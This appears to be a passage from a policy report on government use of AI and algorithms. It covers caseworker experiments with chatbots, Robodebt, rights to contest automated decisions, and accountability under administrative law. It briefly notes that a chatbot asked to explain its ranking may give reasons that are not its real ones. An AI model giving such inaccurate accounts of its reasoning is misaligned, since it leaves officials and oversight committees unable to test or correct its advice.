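The Polish figures and the cancellation of the NEH grants both fit this argument well. Requiring a human to approve every cancellation would have changed nothing in the NEH case, because the two DOGE employees had approved them all.

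The Allegheny screeners, however, did what Green thinks people mostly can't do. The Colorado teams seem to have gone further and used a fairly crude score to make better decisions than they made without it. Both groups had information that the software lacked, whereas a Polish clerk had a short interview and a queue of people waiting. The screeners and the Colorado teams also made the same sort of decision every working day, and nobody expected them to agree with the score.

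So human oversight can work, and Green's general claim is too pessimistic, but his proposal is better supported. The two Colorado counties had similar written procedures, with trained workers, team discussions and a score that nobody had to follow. An official could not have told from reading them which one would help children. Finding out required a trial with hospital records, which is the kind of evidence Green wants agencies to produce.

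A requirement like this could also keep useful tools out. In the county Grimon and Mills studied, the alternative to the score was the old procedure, which nobody had ever had to prove in a trial. Zerilli and colleagues suggest that where a machine performs much better than people at part of a task, officials should be barred from interfering with its output. Few oversight policies would allow this. Such a ban may be sensible for adding up benefit payments, but it is much less useful for ranking policies, because people disagree about what a good ranking is and nobody can show that the machine's is better.

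### Caseworkers with a chatbot

Language models differ from these older tools because they can answer almost any question, and in sentences. The most informative recent experiment took place in Los Angeles, with caseworkers who help people apply for food stamps. They work for nonprofit organisations, not the government, but deal with the same rules as a benefits office. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) gave 125 caseworkers 45 difficult multiple-choice questions each. Thirty-one caseworkers worked alone, and 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside every question. Because the researchers prepared the suggestions beforehand and decided how many would be wrong, from none to 21 out of 45, the results won't go out of date just because chatbots improve.

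Caseworkers without a chatbot got 49% of the answers right, while those with a chatbot that was right at least 96% of the time got 76%. Even a chatbot that was right only 53% to 73% of the time raised caseworkers' accuracy by 8 percentage points.

The averages hide what happened when the chatbot was wrong. The table covers the 35 questions on which some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion.

| Questions | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
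|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| Medium | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| Hard | 22% | 68% | 13% |

Many caseworkers gave wrong answers to easy questions that they would have answered correctly on their own. The figures for easy questions are rough because there were only four, but accuracy fell at every level of difficulty, by about 18 points on average.

One can use the table to work out how accurate a chatbot must be to help caseworkers. If it is right with probability p, they will get about 85p + 30(1 − p) per cent of the easy questions right, which is better than the 75% they manage alone only if p is above about 0.8. On the hard questions, a chatbot helps if it is right more than one time in six. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that helps a newcomer could make an experienced official less accurate.

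The calculation assumes that people respond to a suggestion in the same way however reliable the chatbot is, and in the experiment this was roughly true. Caseworkers said they had followed about 70% of the suggestions, and the share didn't depend noticeably on the chatbot's quality. Their estimates of its accuracy were almost unrelated to its real accuracy (a correlation of 0.04). They also often failed to use correct advice, missing about a third of the hard questions even with a chatbot that was never wrong.

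In some ways the experiment was harder than office work. The researchers asked caseworkers not to look anything up, whereas in an office they could check the manual if they doubted a suggestion. The typical answer also took well under a minute. But the experiment spared them the work of writing a prompt, and 37% of them failed an attention check, though such inattention is probably not unusual on a busy day. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports another problem from a 14-week pilot of the chatbot that inspired the experiment, where caseworkers tended to use it less as time went on.

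Officials themselves took part in a smaller trial in Colorado's unemployment office, reported in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026). The trial tested a language model that drafted follow-up questions for claimants and employers. Eight adjudicators, who decide whether people qualify for benefits, worked on old cases, with the model in some weeks and without it in others. All eight found the model useful and said they would use it at least sometimes. But it saved them an average of four seconds per case, which could easily be chance, and reviewers who didn't know which drafts had involved the model saw no overall improvement.

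An agency would have bought the tool if it had relied on user satisfaction or compared the tool's drafts with old paperwork. Reviewers tended to prefer the model's unedited questions to those the office had originally sent, but they also preferred the questions that adjudicators wrote without help during the trial. The adjudicators may have been unusually good, or may have taken more care because they were in a trial. The model was a small one that could run on the agency's secure system, and a stronger model might do better. Two of the eight adjudicators, whose unaided drafts were weaker than their colleagues', did improve with the tool.

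In *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context*, Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues (2025) also ran an experiment with generative AI at Ireland's central bank, with mixed results. They measured how well people did a task, so the results don't show whether staff would act on a recommendation they ought to reject.

### Are paragraphs harder to resist than numbers?

Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, use the example of British policing to argue that officials will find a language model's output harder to resist than a risk score. An officer sees a score as something to evaluate, knowing that it comes from a narrow tool with a known error rate, and adds information unavailable to the tool. A language model writes the whole assessment in the kind of prose the officer would expect from a colleague, which is persuasive whether or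 not the assessment is right.

Hackenburg and colleagues studied persuasion using 19 language models and nearly 77,000 participants. Changes in training and prompting that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

Relins and Birks argue that to find a mistake in an analysis, an officer has to know the correct analysis or work it out. Only officers who could have done the analysis without the model can therefore check it, so a police force has to trade time saved against real oversight. They want forces to pause operational use of such models until there is evidence on how the models behave in specific police tasks.

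The logical point is too strong, because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. A reviewer can confirm in a minute that a cited study exists or that the costs add up, without redoing the work. The argument is much stronger for omissions and framing, such as the faster claims process that a reviewer of the rent paper could easily miss.

The claim about persuasion has mixed support. The Los Angeles caseworkers ignored many of the chatbot's correct suggestions, so people do not always follow a chatbot's advice. But these caseworkers were answering short factual questions, and a long, well-argued assessment may affect people differently.

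The Douglas County transcripts suggest one reason officials might find a language model's advice harder to dismiss than a score. Workers there dismissed a score because the software hadn't read the report and had no information about the custody dispute or the new counsellor. A language model could read the report and mention both, so the workers would lose their usual grounds for ignoring its advice. In many cases this would be an improvement, because the model would have taken those facts into account. But the workers would also lose those grounds when the advice was wrong.

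The closest evidence on policy comes from members of the public. Fisher and colleagues (2024) had people talk to a politically biased language model and then decide how to divide public money. As *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, participants moved towards the model's bias even when it went against their own party, largely without noticing. This is the reverse of the selective adherence seen among the Dutch police officers, who followed advice that suited them. The conversation may explain the difference, but ordinary citizens may also have weaker views on a budget than police officers have on policing.

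None of these studies gave officials the same recommendations both as a number and as a page of prose, with some of the recommendations wrong. Until a study does, Relins and Birks's suspicion is reasonable but has only some indirect support.

### From cases to policies

Nearly all this evidence is about decisions on individual people. A call screener makes many such decisions, and sometimes learns within weeks that one was a mistake. A minister decides once whether to extend the rent supplement, and the results take years to appear, by which time rents, jobs and other policies will have changed. The decision is also political, so a minister may rightly reject the best-supported option because the party promised something else.

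The effect of AI advice on policy is very hard to measure. Grimon and Mills needed a sample of thousands of children to detect a modest effect on harm. No government makes thousands of policy decisions about rent supplements, and none would let a researcher choose at random which decisions officials make with an AI briefing.

*When Politicians Mistake AI Hype for Strategy* (Tavares, 2025) reports that Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in 2025 that he used ChatGPT for a "second opinion" on policy. Leaders are already using these tools, but very few published experiments, if any, have had officials choose a policy after reading a language model's advice.

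Researchers have mostly asked policy staff for their opinions. Public Service Research Group's *The future of Generative AI in policy work* (2025) draws on the views of 37 senior Australian public servants. For *GenAI*, Burlacu asked 813 policymakers in Italy to choose between research summaries that differed in price, delivery time and who had produced them. They strongly disliked summaries made entirely by AI, even cheap and fast ones, and liked best those that AI had written and experts had reviewed. Learning that someone had tested the AI for this kind of work made them more willing to accept it. These choices were hypothetical, though, and a policymaker who is short of time may take whichever summary is ready.

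A trial listed in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists announce experiments before running them, will give AI tools to about 60 officials who write or review policy documents. It will measure their attitudes to evidence and how much they use the platform. These measures won't show whether officials accept bad advice, and 60 people may be too few to test that. Suppose researchers gave a flawed recommendation to two groups of 30 officials, one with an analyst's help and one without, and about half of all the officials accepted it. The difference between the groups' acceptance rates would have to be about 25 percentage points to be statistically significant by the usual standard.

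Researchers could run larger experiments of this kind. They could write briefings on invented policies, plant errors in some of them, such as wrong costs or a missing obvious option, and see which errors officials catch. These experiments would not show whether the policies would work.

Until then, one has to judge which of the older findings apply. Selective adherence probably does, and it may well be stronger in politics, since ministers hold office because of their views and seldom get the quick feedback that might correct a call screener. The British ministry behind the probation reform ignored advice without the help of an algorithm, and a minister who can also ask a chatbot to argue the opposite case will find that easier to do.

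The shift that Green and Chen found seems likely to occur among ministers too. If a ranked list gives a figure for evictions prevented but none for the strain on benefits offices, ministers will probably give evictions more weight than they otherwise would. Green and Chen's participants were ordinary people, but that matters less here because most ministers aren't trained in statistics either.

The good results from child protection are harder to transfer. The screeners in Allegheny County caught wrong scores because they had the caller's account and could consult the same records the tool used. A minister who reads a chatbot's answer about housing usually has nothing comparable to check it against, unless an adviser supplies it. The Colorado teams also knew exactly what their tool left out. It is much harder to know what a language model has missed when it has processed thousands of documents.

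The Polish clerks have less in common with a minister, who has far more power and usually more confidence, than with an analyst whose job has shrunk to reviewing automated drafts. Like the clerks, that analyst handles one document after another under time pressure and has to explain any change to a superior. If the software is usually right, the analyst will get little practice at finding mistakes. A department could at least count how often its reviewers change a draft's recommendation, and plant a few errors to see how many they catch. A change rate close to the clerks' 0.58% would be a reason for concern.

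## Contestation: who can object, to what, and when

People outside a department often know things its reviewers don't. A tenant may know that the benefits office has the wrong income on file, and a housing charity may know why a whole scheme won't work. Contestation means challenging a recommendation, its reasons or its model before someone who can change the outcome.

### What a working challenge needs

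Suppose software at a benefits office rejects a tenant's claim for the rent supplement. To challenge the decision, the tenant needs notice that software helped make it, reasons they can follow, and access to the evidence, such as the income figure on file. They also need enough time to find their payslips, a forum such as a tribunal, and someone there with the power to change the result. A challenge can fail if any of these is missing. The scholars who lost their NEH grants were notified but weren't told the real reasons. The agency's acting chair could read the reasons but had no practical power to reject them.

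In *Challenging the Machine*, Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) made recommendations after a workshop with American officials, technology companies and advocates. They want agencies to be able to reproduce a decision on appeal, getting the same output from the same inputs. A language model may fail this test because it can give different answers to the same question. They also want people to be able to present facts that the software never considered. For example, if the law pays for medically necessary treatment, a patient should be free to prove necessity in ways the model doesn't take into account.

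They would apply all this to decision support too. If a loan officer has to refuse everyone with a credit score of 580 or less, the score determines the decision, even though the officer issues it.

Agencies should also count the challenges, since a large number may point to a fault in the system. A small number is much weaker evidence that the system works, because many people on low incomes can't pay a lawyer or take a day off to argue about a benefit.

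### A decision, a model or a policy

People can object to a single decision, to the model behind many decisions, or to the goal of the policy.

| Target | A typical objection | Who usually raises it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| One decision | "You have my income wrong." | The tenant | After the refusal |
| The model | "Your software misjudges anyone with seasonal work." | Advocacy groups, researchers, auditors | Before the agency adopts it, or when a pattern appears |
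| The policy goal | "Six months of help is too short." | Charities, members of parliament, voters | Before the minister decides, or at the next budget or election |

An appeals officer who corrects one tenant's income usually can't change the software, let alone extend the scheme. The department can therefore lose many appeals and carry on as before, which is roughly what happened in Australia.

### Robodebt

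From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme, popularly known as "Robodebt", to recover supposed welfare overpayments. Its central calculation was a division by 26, which didn't require AI.

Australians on income support had to report their earnings every fortnight, but the tax office knew only their annual earnings. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the scheme spread the annual figure evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the average was higher, the Department of Human Services inferred that the person had under-reported their income.

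Suppose a hypothetical person earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no earnings while on benefits. Their annual earnings of A$13,000 average A$500 a fortnight, so the system would treat them as having A$500 in unreported earnings in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. Averaging is accurate only for people with steady earnings, which many people on benefits don't have.

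The department then invited the person to prove the inference wrong, and demanded repayment if they couldn't. Normally, whoever claims a debt has to prove it. The scheme covered years as far back as 2010–11, so a person might need payslips from an employer that had since closed. Internal legal advice also seems to have assumed that a debt produced by averaging meant the person had failed to report a change in income, a failure that could lead to a penalty. The later public inquiry called this "an extraordinary assumption", in a passage reproduced by Self-Employed Australia, an advocacy group.

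The government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business, a trade publication. That averages about A$4,000 per person.

In November 2014, before the scheme began, government lawyers advised the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, that the proposed averaging "did not accord with legislation", according to LSJ, a lawyers' magazine. But the proposal that went to a Cabinet committee in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem, so ministers who might have objected to averaging couldn't have learned about it from that document. The proposal was one of 51 budget proposals from the same portfolio, and the committee approved it.

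By the end of 2016 the scheme was attracting public criticism, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about government, began investigating it. The public inquiry later found that Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, hadn't mentioned the 2014 advice when she met the Ombudsman's staff. When the department eventually handed over the advice, it falsely claimed that the advice concerned a different version of the scheme. In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with the law, and the department restarted it after a pause.

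Individual appeals did little more to stop the scheme. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal repeatedly rejected income averaging. A person who won could have their own debt removed, but the department kept using the same formula on everyone else.

In September 2019, nearly five years after the first legal warning, the Solicitor-General (one of the government's most senior lawyers) advised that parts of the averaging process broke social security law. The government then stopped raising debts from averages alone, cancelled the existing ones and promised to repay the money.

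A royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, reported on Robodebt in July 2023. It called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in Albanese's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, was also dismayed that the Ombudsman, the tribunal and two other watchdogs had not hindered the scheme, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*.

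The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) made 57 recommendations. The commission recommended a clear route to review for anyone affected by an automated decision, a plain-language explanation of the process, and published rules and algorithms that independent experts could examine. It also recommended that Cabinet ministers receive any legal advice on whether a proposal needs a change in the law along with the proposal, and that senior officials be told about important tribunal rulings. Draft legal advice should be completed within three months or dropped for a recorded reason; otherwise a department can leave unwelcome advice in draft indefinitely.

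The commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first declined to investigate because it thought it was "unlikely" to find significant new evidence, The New Daily (2024) reported. The anti-corruption commission opened an investigation in April 2025, and in March 2026 it found that two former officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, and Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services staff who were preparing the Cabinet proposal. It found that the other four, including the former prime minister Scott Morrison, had not acted corruptly. Nobody will be prosecuted over these findings, because key admissions made to the investigators can't be used in a criminal trial.

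By then the government had carried out the recommendations on budget proposals and on dealing with the Ombudsman. Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, was still asking for stronger regulation of automated decisions in *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026).

Robodebt suggests that human advisers are not enough protection. The departments had plenty of lawyers, and some gave the right advice before the scheme started, but other officials either didn't pass it on or misdescribed it. Neilson (2023) recounts in *‘Compromised’ in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* that in 2017 the Social Services legal team even sought advice to justify the averaging. Automation did its harm mostly through scale, because the department could demand money from hundreds of thousands of people without staff first having to establish that each of them owed it.

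### Evidence that should overturn a decision

Someone who thinks a model has judged them wrongly has to show it, and asking how the model works, which is the usual advice, often doesn't help much. For example, an explanation of a refused loan might show that asking for more money would have improved the applicant's chances. This suggests that the model is probably wrong about somebody, but the refusal may still be correct.

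Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, propose three better grounds for a challenge. The simplest is that the data were wrong. People should be able to see the facts the model used about them and rerun it with corrected ones.

A person can also object to a decision when equally good models disagree about it. Suppose a bank trains 100 models on the same data, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random numbers used at the start of training. All 100 predict about equally well overall, but 70 refuse a particular applicant and 30 accept. If the applicant's data warrant a refusal, 30 models are wrong, and if they warrant a loan, 70 are wrong. The bank's own model is in effect a random pick from the 100, so the chance that it got this applicant wrong is at least 30%.

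The calculation assumes that the applicant's data are correct and that the bank has no good reason to prefer its own model. A 30% chance of error is a good reason for a person to review the case, but it doesn't show that the applicant deserves the loan. Agreement among the models proves even less, because they may share a mistake. For example, a hundred programs that all divided annual income by 26, as Robodebt did, would have produced the same wrong debts.

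The strongest ground for an objection is evidence the model didn't use. If software flags a student's essay for cheating, the student might produce early drafts and a version history showing how the essay developed. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that an ideal model with more evidence makes, on average, no more mistakes than one with less. In practice, most models can't process an unexpected kind of evidence, so a person has to weigh it. A current language model could read the drafts, but someone would still have to allow it to change the result.

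This approach assumes that both sides want the right answer, as a bank does when it wants to lend to people who will repay. But the officials behind Robodebt wanted savings. Freiesleben and colleagues leave open who should gather the evidence, or mediate, when interests conflict like this.

The argument from disagreement applies only partly to policies. If several good language models rank the three heatwave plans differently, as other models did when they labelled public comments, the minister should ask why. But the 30% figure depends on there being one right answer, and the rankings may differ because the models give different weights to lives and money. Neglected evidence is a much better basis for objecting to a policy. The benefits worker's point that claims take seven weeks could change the advice on the rent supplement, whichever model wrote it.

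### Explanation and justification

The Department of Human Services could have explained any Robodebt demand in one sentence, by saying that the person's annual income, divided by 26, was more than they had reported. That explanation is clear and true, but it doesn't justify asking anyone for money, because it gives only the cause of the output. A justification would give a reason to think the output is right by some standard, such as the law or fairness.

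Pamuk argues in *Beyond Transparency* that the explanations usually proposed for government algorithms can leave citizens dependent on other people. One kind of explanation identifies what a person would have to change to get a different result. In March 2025 the US State Department announced that it would use AI to search foreign students' social media for signs of support for terrorist groups, and revoke the visas of students who appeared to show it. Pamuk imagines a student who loses their visa this way and learns that they would have kept it if their posts hadn't contained certain phrases. Other students could then protect themselves by avoiding those phrases, but they would learn nothing about whether the policy was right. The government would also gain some control over what they write.

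The other common proposal is transparency, which means publishing the model's design, its inputs and how much each input counts. Pamuk objects that this gives most people more information than they can interpret without experts, who often work for the companies that built the system. Officials may depend on the same experts. The experts can then choose what to emphasise, and they have to make judgements about fairness that nobody elected them to make. Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga (2025) similarly argue in *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* that publishing information achieves little if the public can't understand it or do anything with it.

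Pamuk's alternative is a "system-level justification". Officials would have to publicly defend the system's purpose, how well it serves that purpose, and who gains and loses from it. The public would judge their defense by political as well as legal standards.

Pamuk's best example is the algorithm that set British school-leavers' A-level grades when the pandemic stopped exams. Almost 40% of students got lower grades than they had expected, and good students at large state schools lost most. The government explained that it had wanted to limit grade inflation and keep results in line with earlier years. People could connect those aims to the students who had lost out, and were furious. The head of the exams regulator and the most senior official at the education department left their posts. The algorithm had broken no law, so it would have passed a purely legal test.

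By contrast, Allegheny County published a great deal about its child-protection score and paid for outside evaluations. Researchers still disagree about whether the score is fair to black and poor families, and Pamuk complains that the county has never publicly defended the trade-offs behind it.

The A-level students had some advantages, though. They all got their results at about the same time, could compare them, and had parents and teachers to protest with them. People received Robodebt demands separately, and many were poor and some ashamed. Pamuk accepts that a justification works only if the public is paying attention and can punish officials. A skilful minister can also justify a bad system in attractive terms, and then people need the technical details to show that the claims are false.

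Experts can also work for the public, as did the lawyers who obtained the prompt behind the NEH cancellations. Citizens can now ask a language model to explain a technical document, which makes them less dependent on experts but somewhat dependent on the company that runs the model.

Pamuk's proposal suits a ranked list of policies better than the usual explanations do, because the public can argue about pricing a life at £9 million but can hardly argue about a printout of the model's parameters.

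### Who reads the public's comments?

American law gives people a chance to challenge a policy before it takes effect. Under a process called notice and comment, an agency that wants to make a rule normally has to publish a proposal, invite comments, and consider and respond to them before it issues the final version. The agency doesn't have to do what most commenters want, but a court can overturn the rule if the agency fails to reason about what they said.

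Some agencies now have AI do part of the reading. The Department of Transportation is using AI agents to categorise comments and detect whether they are favourable, according to the Bloomberg report excerpted by SEJ. Former officials warn in the report that courts may overturn rules made with AI. The worry is that an agency can't show it reasoned properly if it can't tell how its software reached a conclusion.

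Outsiders often don't know what an agency is doing with their comments. In July 2025 Student Defense, a legal advocacy group, asked the Department of Education for records on whether and how it used AI to analyse public comments. It received no answer and sued in October (Student Defense, 2025). The suit seeks the records and doesn't ask the court to ban the practice.

In *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking*, Ascher suggests a cheaper way to ask about an agency's use of AI, which is to put the questions in a comment on the rule. Ascher's organisation, Governing for Impact, did this with a proposed rule on federal employment. It asked whether the agency had used AI, which product and prompts it had used, what the AI had produced, and how staff had checked the output. Courts already expect agencies to disclose the important facts behind a rule and to explain the assumptions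 in any computer model they use. Ascher concedes that these requirements may not cover every use of AI, but thinks an agency would probably at least have to give a reasoned reply to the comment.

Commenters can lose a good deal if no person reads their comments. A label such as "opposes" reduces an argument to a vote, although notice and comment is not a vote. The convenience store worker who wrote that perishable food would spoil gave officials a reason to change one part of the rule. A good model can extract that reason and even draft a reply, but the reason can't persuade anyone unless an official with some influence over the rule sees it. Otherwise, the agency may publish a polite answer to an argument that none of its staff has considered.

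Without software, however, people may not read every comment carefully. If an agency gets 50,000 comments and each takes two minutes to read, reading them all takes about 1,670 hours, or most of a year's work for one person. A hurried agency may read only a sample, which would probably not include the store worker's letter. Software can at least process every comment, including those in other languages, and pick out an unusual argument among thousands of form letters. If 48,000 of the comments are copies, staff can read the remaining 2,000 in about 67 hours. Using AI to sort comments this way seems better than having it decide what all 50,000 people meant.

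Landau and colleagues warn that AI bots could flood agencies with comments, which may soon leave agencies little choice but to use software to screen them. The filters will then have to distinguish comments generated by bots from those that people wrote with a chatbot's help, and they will sometimes reject a real person's comment by mistake.

Timing also limits what commenters can do. They respond to a proposal the agency has already written, so if a tool chose which rules to repeal, with deletion as the default, they can comment only after that choice. Landau and colleagues want agencies to consult the public before adopting such a system, when it would be easiest to change or abandon.

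### Rights in EU and British law

European law gives individuals stronger rights to object, but only to certain decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. If such a decision is allowed under a contract or with the person's consent, that person can contest it, give their own view and ask for a human to step in. If a national law authorises the decision, as is common in government, that law must provide suitable safeguards.

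The word "solely" could make the right easy to avoid, since an organisation can always have someone click "approve". But in a 2023 case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice read the article broadly, holding that producing a score can itself count as the decision if a lender relies heavily on it. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR already entitles people to much of the evidence they recommend, including a chance to test the model with different inputs, though the regulation's wording is vague enough that a court might disagree.

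Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that a person makes using a system's output. It applies to most uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as deciding who gets public benefits. Someone who believes such a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for a clear explanation of the AI's role and of the main elements of the decision. The article doesn't itself give them a right to a new decision. In Pamuk's terms, they can demand an explanation but not necessarily a justification.

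The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 86. EU lawmakers have since moved to postpone the main rules on high-risk systems, to December 2027 for uses such as benefits. Article 86 is in a different part of the Act, but it depends on the rules that define a high-risk system, so people may struggle to use it until those rules apply.

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and changed it with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new rules let organisations automate important decisions about people in more situations, with tighter limits where the decision uses sensitive data such as health records. The organisation must tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and get a human to intervene. These safeguards apply only when the decision was made without "meaningful human involvement". A person would therefore lose them if an official had examined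 the case, but should keep them if the official only clicked "approve".

All these rights belong to the person a decision is about. A ranked list of policies isn't about anyone in particular, so it triggers none of them, even if it affects far more people than any single benefit claim.

Suppose a chatbot ranks the options for the rent supplement, and the minister follows its ranking by extending the payment only to families with children. A childless tenant loses the money in month seven. If software refuses the claim, the tenant can ask for a check by a human, who will correctly find that the tenant has no children. The tenant has no right under these laws to ask why the ranking put families first, or whether anyone noticed that it counted only evictions that reached court.

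A right for every citizen to contest every ranking would be unworkable, and citizens have never had such a right against civil servants' advice. They challenge policies through parliament, consultations, the press, elections and sometimes the courts. They can still do so when a minister uses AI, but the tenant's member of parliament can ask about the ranking only if they know it exists. None of these individual rights requires a minister to disclose its existence.

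## Who answers for a decision that a model recommended

Suppose the tenant's member of parliament does find out about the ranking, and a committee asks the minister why only families kept the rent supplement. In 2007, Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, described accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify what they did, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Here the minister is the actor and the committee is the forum.

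If an analyst had written the advice, the committee could ask the department why the advice counted only evictions that reached court, and the department could ask the analyst. The analyst might say that better data would have taken three months to collect. The committee could then judge whether that reason was good enough.

Without the analyst, the minister can still say why they liked the recommendation, but nobody can say why the chatbot put this option first or left out faster claims processing. If the minister asks it, the reasons it gives may not be the real ones. The committee then has no reliable explanation to test and can judge little except the result. If the scheme goes badly, the minister may still lose their job, but the committee will have learned nothing that helps the next minister.

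Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, distinguishes understanding the reasons for a decision from knowing who is responsible for it. A minister who acts alone on a chatbot's ranking is, if anything, easier to hold responsible than one with forty advisers, but a committee reviewing the decision cannot get the reasons for it.

### Many hands, and the nearest person

Most decisions involve more people than that. The political theorist Dennis Thompson wrote in 1980 about "the problem of many hands": when dozens of officials contribute to a decision, each can say, often truthfully, that it would have happened without them. AI adds contributors outside the department, such as the company that trained the model and the contractor who built a tool around it. If the rent paper leaves out the claims process, the cause may be the official's question, a standard prompt that somebody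 wrote a year earlier, a gap in the tool's database or the model itself.

Thompson's answer was to ask what each person did and knew. Australian investigators could do this with Robodebt because the officials left documents and could answer questions. If an automated summary had dropped the legal problem from the Cabinet proposal, the harm might have been the same, but perhaps nobody would have intended to mislead anyone.

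When a system fails, the blame often goes to whoever was closest to the failure. In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called such a person a "moral crumple zone". The front of a car crumples to protect the driver, whereas in Elish's cases a human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. One case was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a misleading indicator light helped confuse the operators about a valve. Another was Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, suddenly leaving the pilots to fly by hand. The pilots also made mistakes. Elish studied a few accidents and didn't measure how often operators are blamed in this way.

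In a policy department, the analyst who reviews automated drafts is the person most likely to be blamed for failures they had little control over. If the analyst reviews thirty papers in a week and one turns out to be wrong, the department can say that a person checked it. But the analyst didn't choose the software or decide how many papers to check in a week. The managers who did should answer for those choices, even if the analyst missed an error they had time to find.

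### What American agencies owe a court

American agencies often have to answer for their decisions in court. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, judges must set aside agency action that is "arbitrary" or "capricious", and they have interpreted those two words as imposing fairly detailed duties on agencies.

An agency has to reason about the problem it is addressing. The Supreme Court's best-known decision on this, Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm (1983), concerned the Reagan administration's repeal of a rule that required airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. The administration had repealed the rule because it expected manufacturers to install belts that people would detach. The Court found the repeal arbitrary, partly because the agency had never considered requiring airbags alone. An agency could lose in court for the same reason if it adopts an automated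 draft that omits an obvious option.

An agency that relies on a model must also explain the model's assumptions and give "a full analytical defense" of anything that challengers dispute. The federal appeals court in Washington developed this duty in pollution cases. In one of them, Eagle-Picher Industries v. EPA (1985), the court upheld the system that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used to score hazardous waste sites out of 100. Sites with at least 28.5 points generally went on a national list for clean-up. A company that disliked its score could use the published formula to see how many points came from, say, groundwater, but a chatbot's ranking has no such formula to check.

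Ascher and Lewis apply this duty to language models in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*. They think an agency would have to explain how it chose the model, what prompts it used, how it checked the output and why it considers the results reliable. They also quote Sierra Club v. Costle (1981), in which an appeals court insisted that responsibility for policy remains "with the agency rather than the computer". In that case, the EPA had used a computer model of the electricity industry to help set limits for coal-fired power stations.

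Agencies must also consider and answer significant public comments. Officials may use summaries of them, but the court in National Small Shipments Traffic Conference v. ICC (1984) warned that relying on "severely skewed" summaries may break the law. According to Ascher and Lewis, DOGE's plan for automated repeal allowed 12 minutes for a person to review each proposal and a hundredth of a second for each comment. At that speed, an agency would finish the 700,000 comments on the EPA's recent standard for fine particles in just under two hours.

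Finally, the agency needs a record of what it considered and its reasons. Under SEC v. Chenery (1943), courts judge an agency's decision by the reasons it gave when it acted. In Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe (1971), the Supreme Court refused to rely on statements written for the lawsuit and called for review of the full record that the official had when deciding. So an agency can't pick a policy from a chatbot's list and work out its reasons only after someone sues.

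Ascher and Lewis conclude that approving a recommendation without examining it would breach these duties, though they call their analysis provisional. The judge in the NEH case didn't have to decide the point. The duties bind agencies but not the president, whom the Supreme Court doesn't count as an agency.

Courts mostly judge an agency's written reasons, and since United States v. Morgan (1941) they have generally refused to question officials about their thinking. This used to work fairly well because it was hard to write two hundred pages of coherent argument without thinking about the subject. A language model can now write that much quickly, so an agency that chose a policy for a bad reason can have a good justification for it within an hour.

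Lawyers could always find a reason for a decision already made, though more slowly than a model can, and judges sometimes caught them. In 2019 the Supreme Court rejected the government's "contrived" reason for adding a citizenship question to the census, after emails and testimony had shown how officials went looking for one. If one official had done the work with a chatbot, there would have been fewer emails, and the chat might have been the only evidence.

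### Which chats become federal records

Whether the chat is kept depends partly on the National Archives, which sets record-keeping rules for federal agencies. The full rules are in its *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*. The cover note, *Memorandum to Federal Agency Records Officers* (2026), is dated 21 August. The rules matter for many people. An official told Will that the government's bulk deals with AI companies had more than 3.4 million users in May.

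According to the guidance, whether AI material becomes a federal record depends on what happens to it afterwards, for instance whether officials rely on it in a decision, send it to colleagues or put it into an agency system. Using AI doesn't by itself create a record. By that test, an agency should keep a model's ranking that determined a policy.

The guidance's examples are narrower. Prompts and answers are likely to be records if someone has saved them in an agency system and used them for official business. An agency hasn't necessarily "received" an answer that exists only on the servers of ChatGPT or Claude. If an official follows a ranking on the screen without saving it, its status is unclear, because the official's reliance on it suggests that it is a record but the lack of a saved copy suggests that it isn't. Each agency is mainly responsible for deciding.

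Agencies can also destroy an "intermediary" record, one used to make a later record, as soon as the later one exists. If the prompts behind a proposed rule fall into this category, an agency could delete them when it finishes the proposal, before anyone outside the agency has read it. The guidance doesn't cover the separate duty to preserve evidence for a lawsuit, but that duty is little help if the agency deletes the prompts before it expects to be sued.

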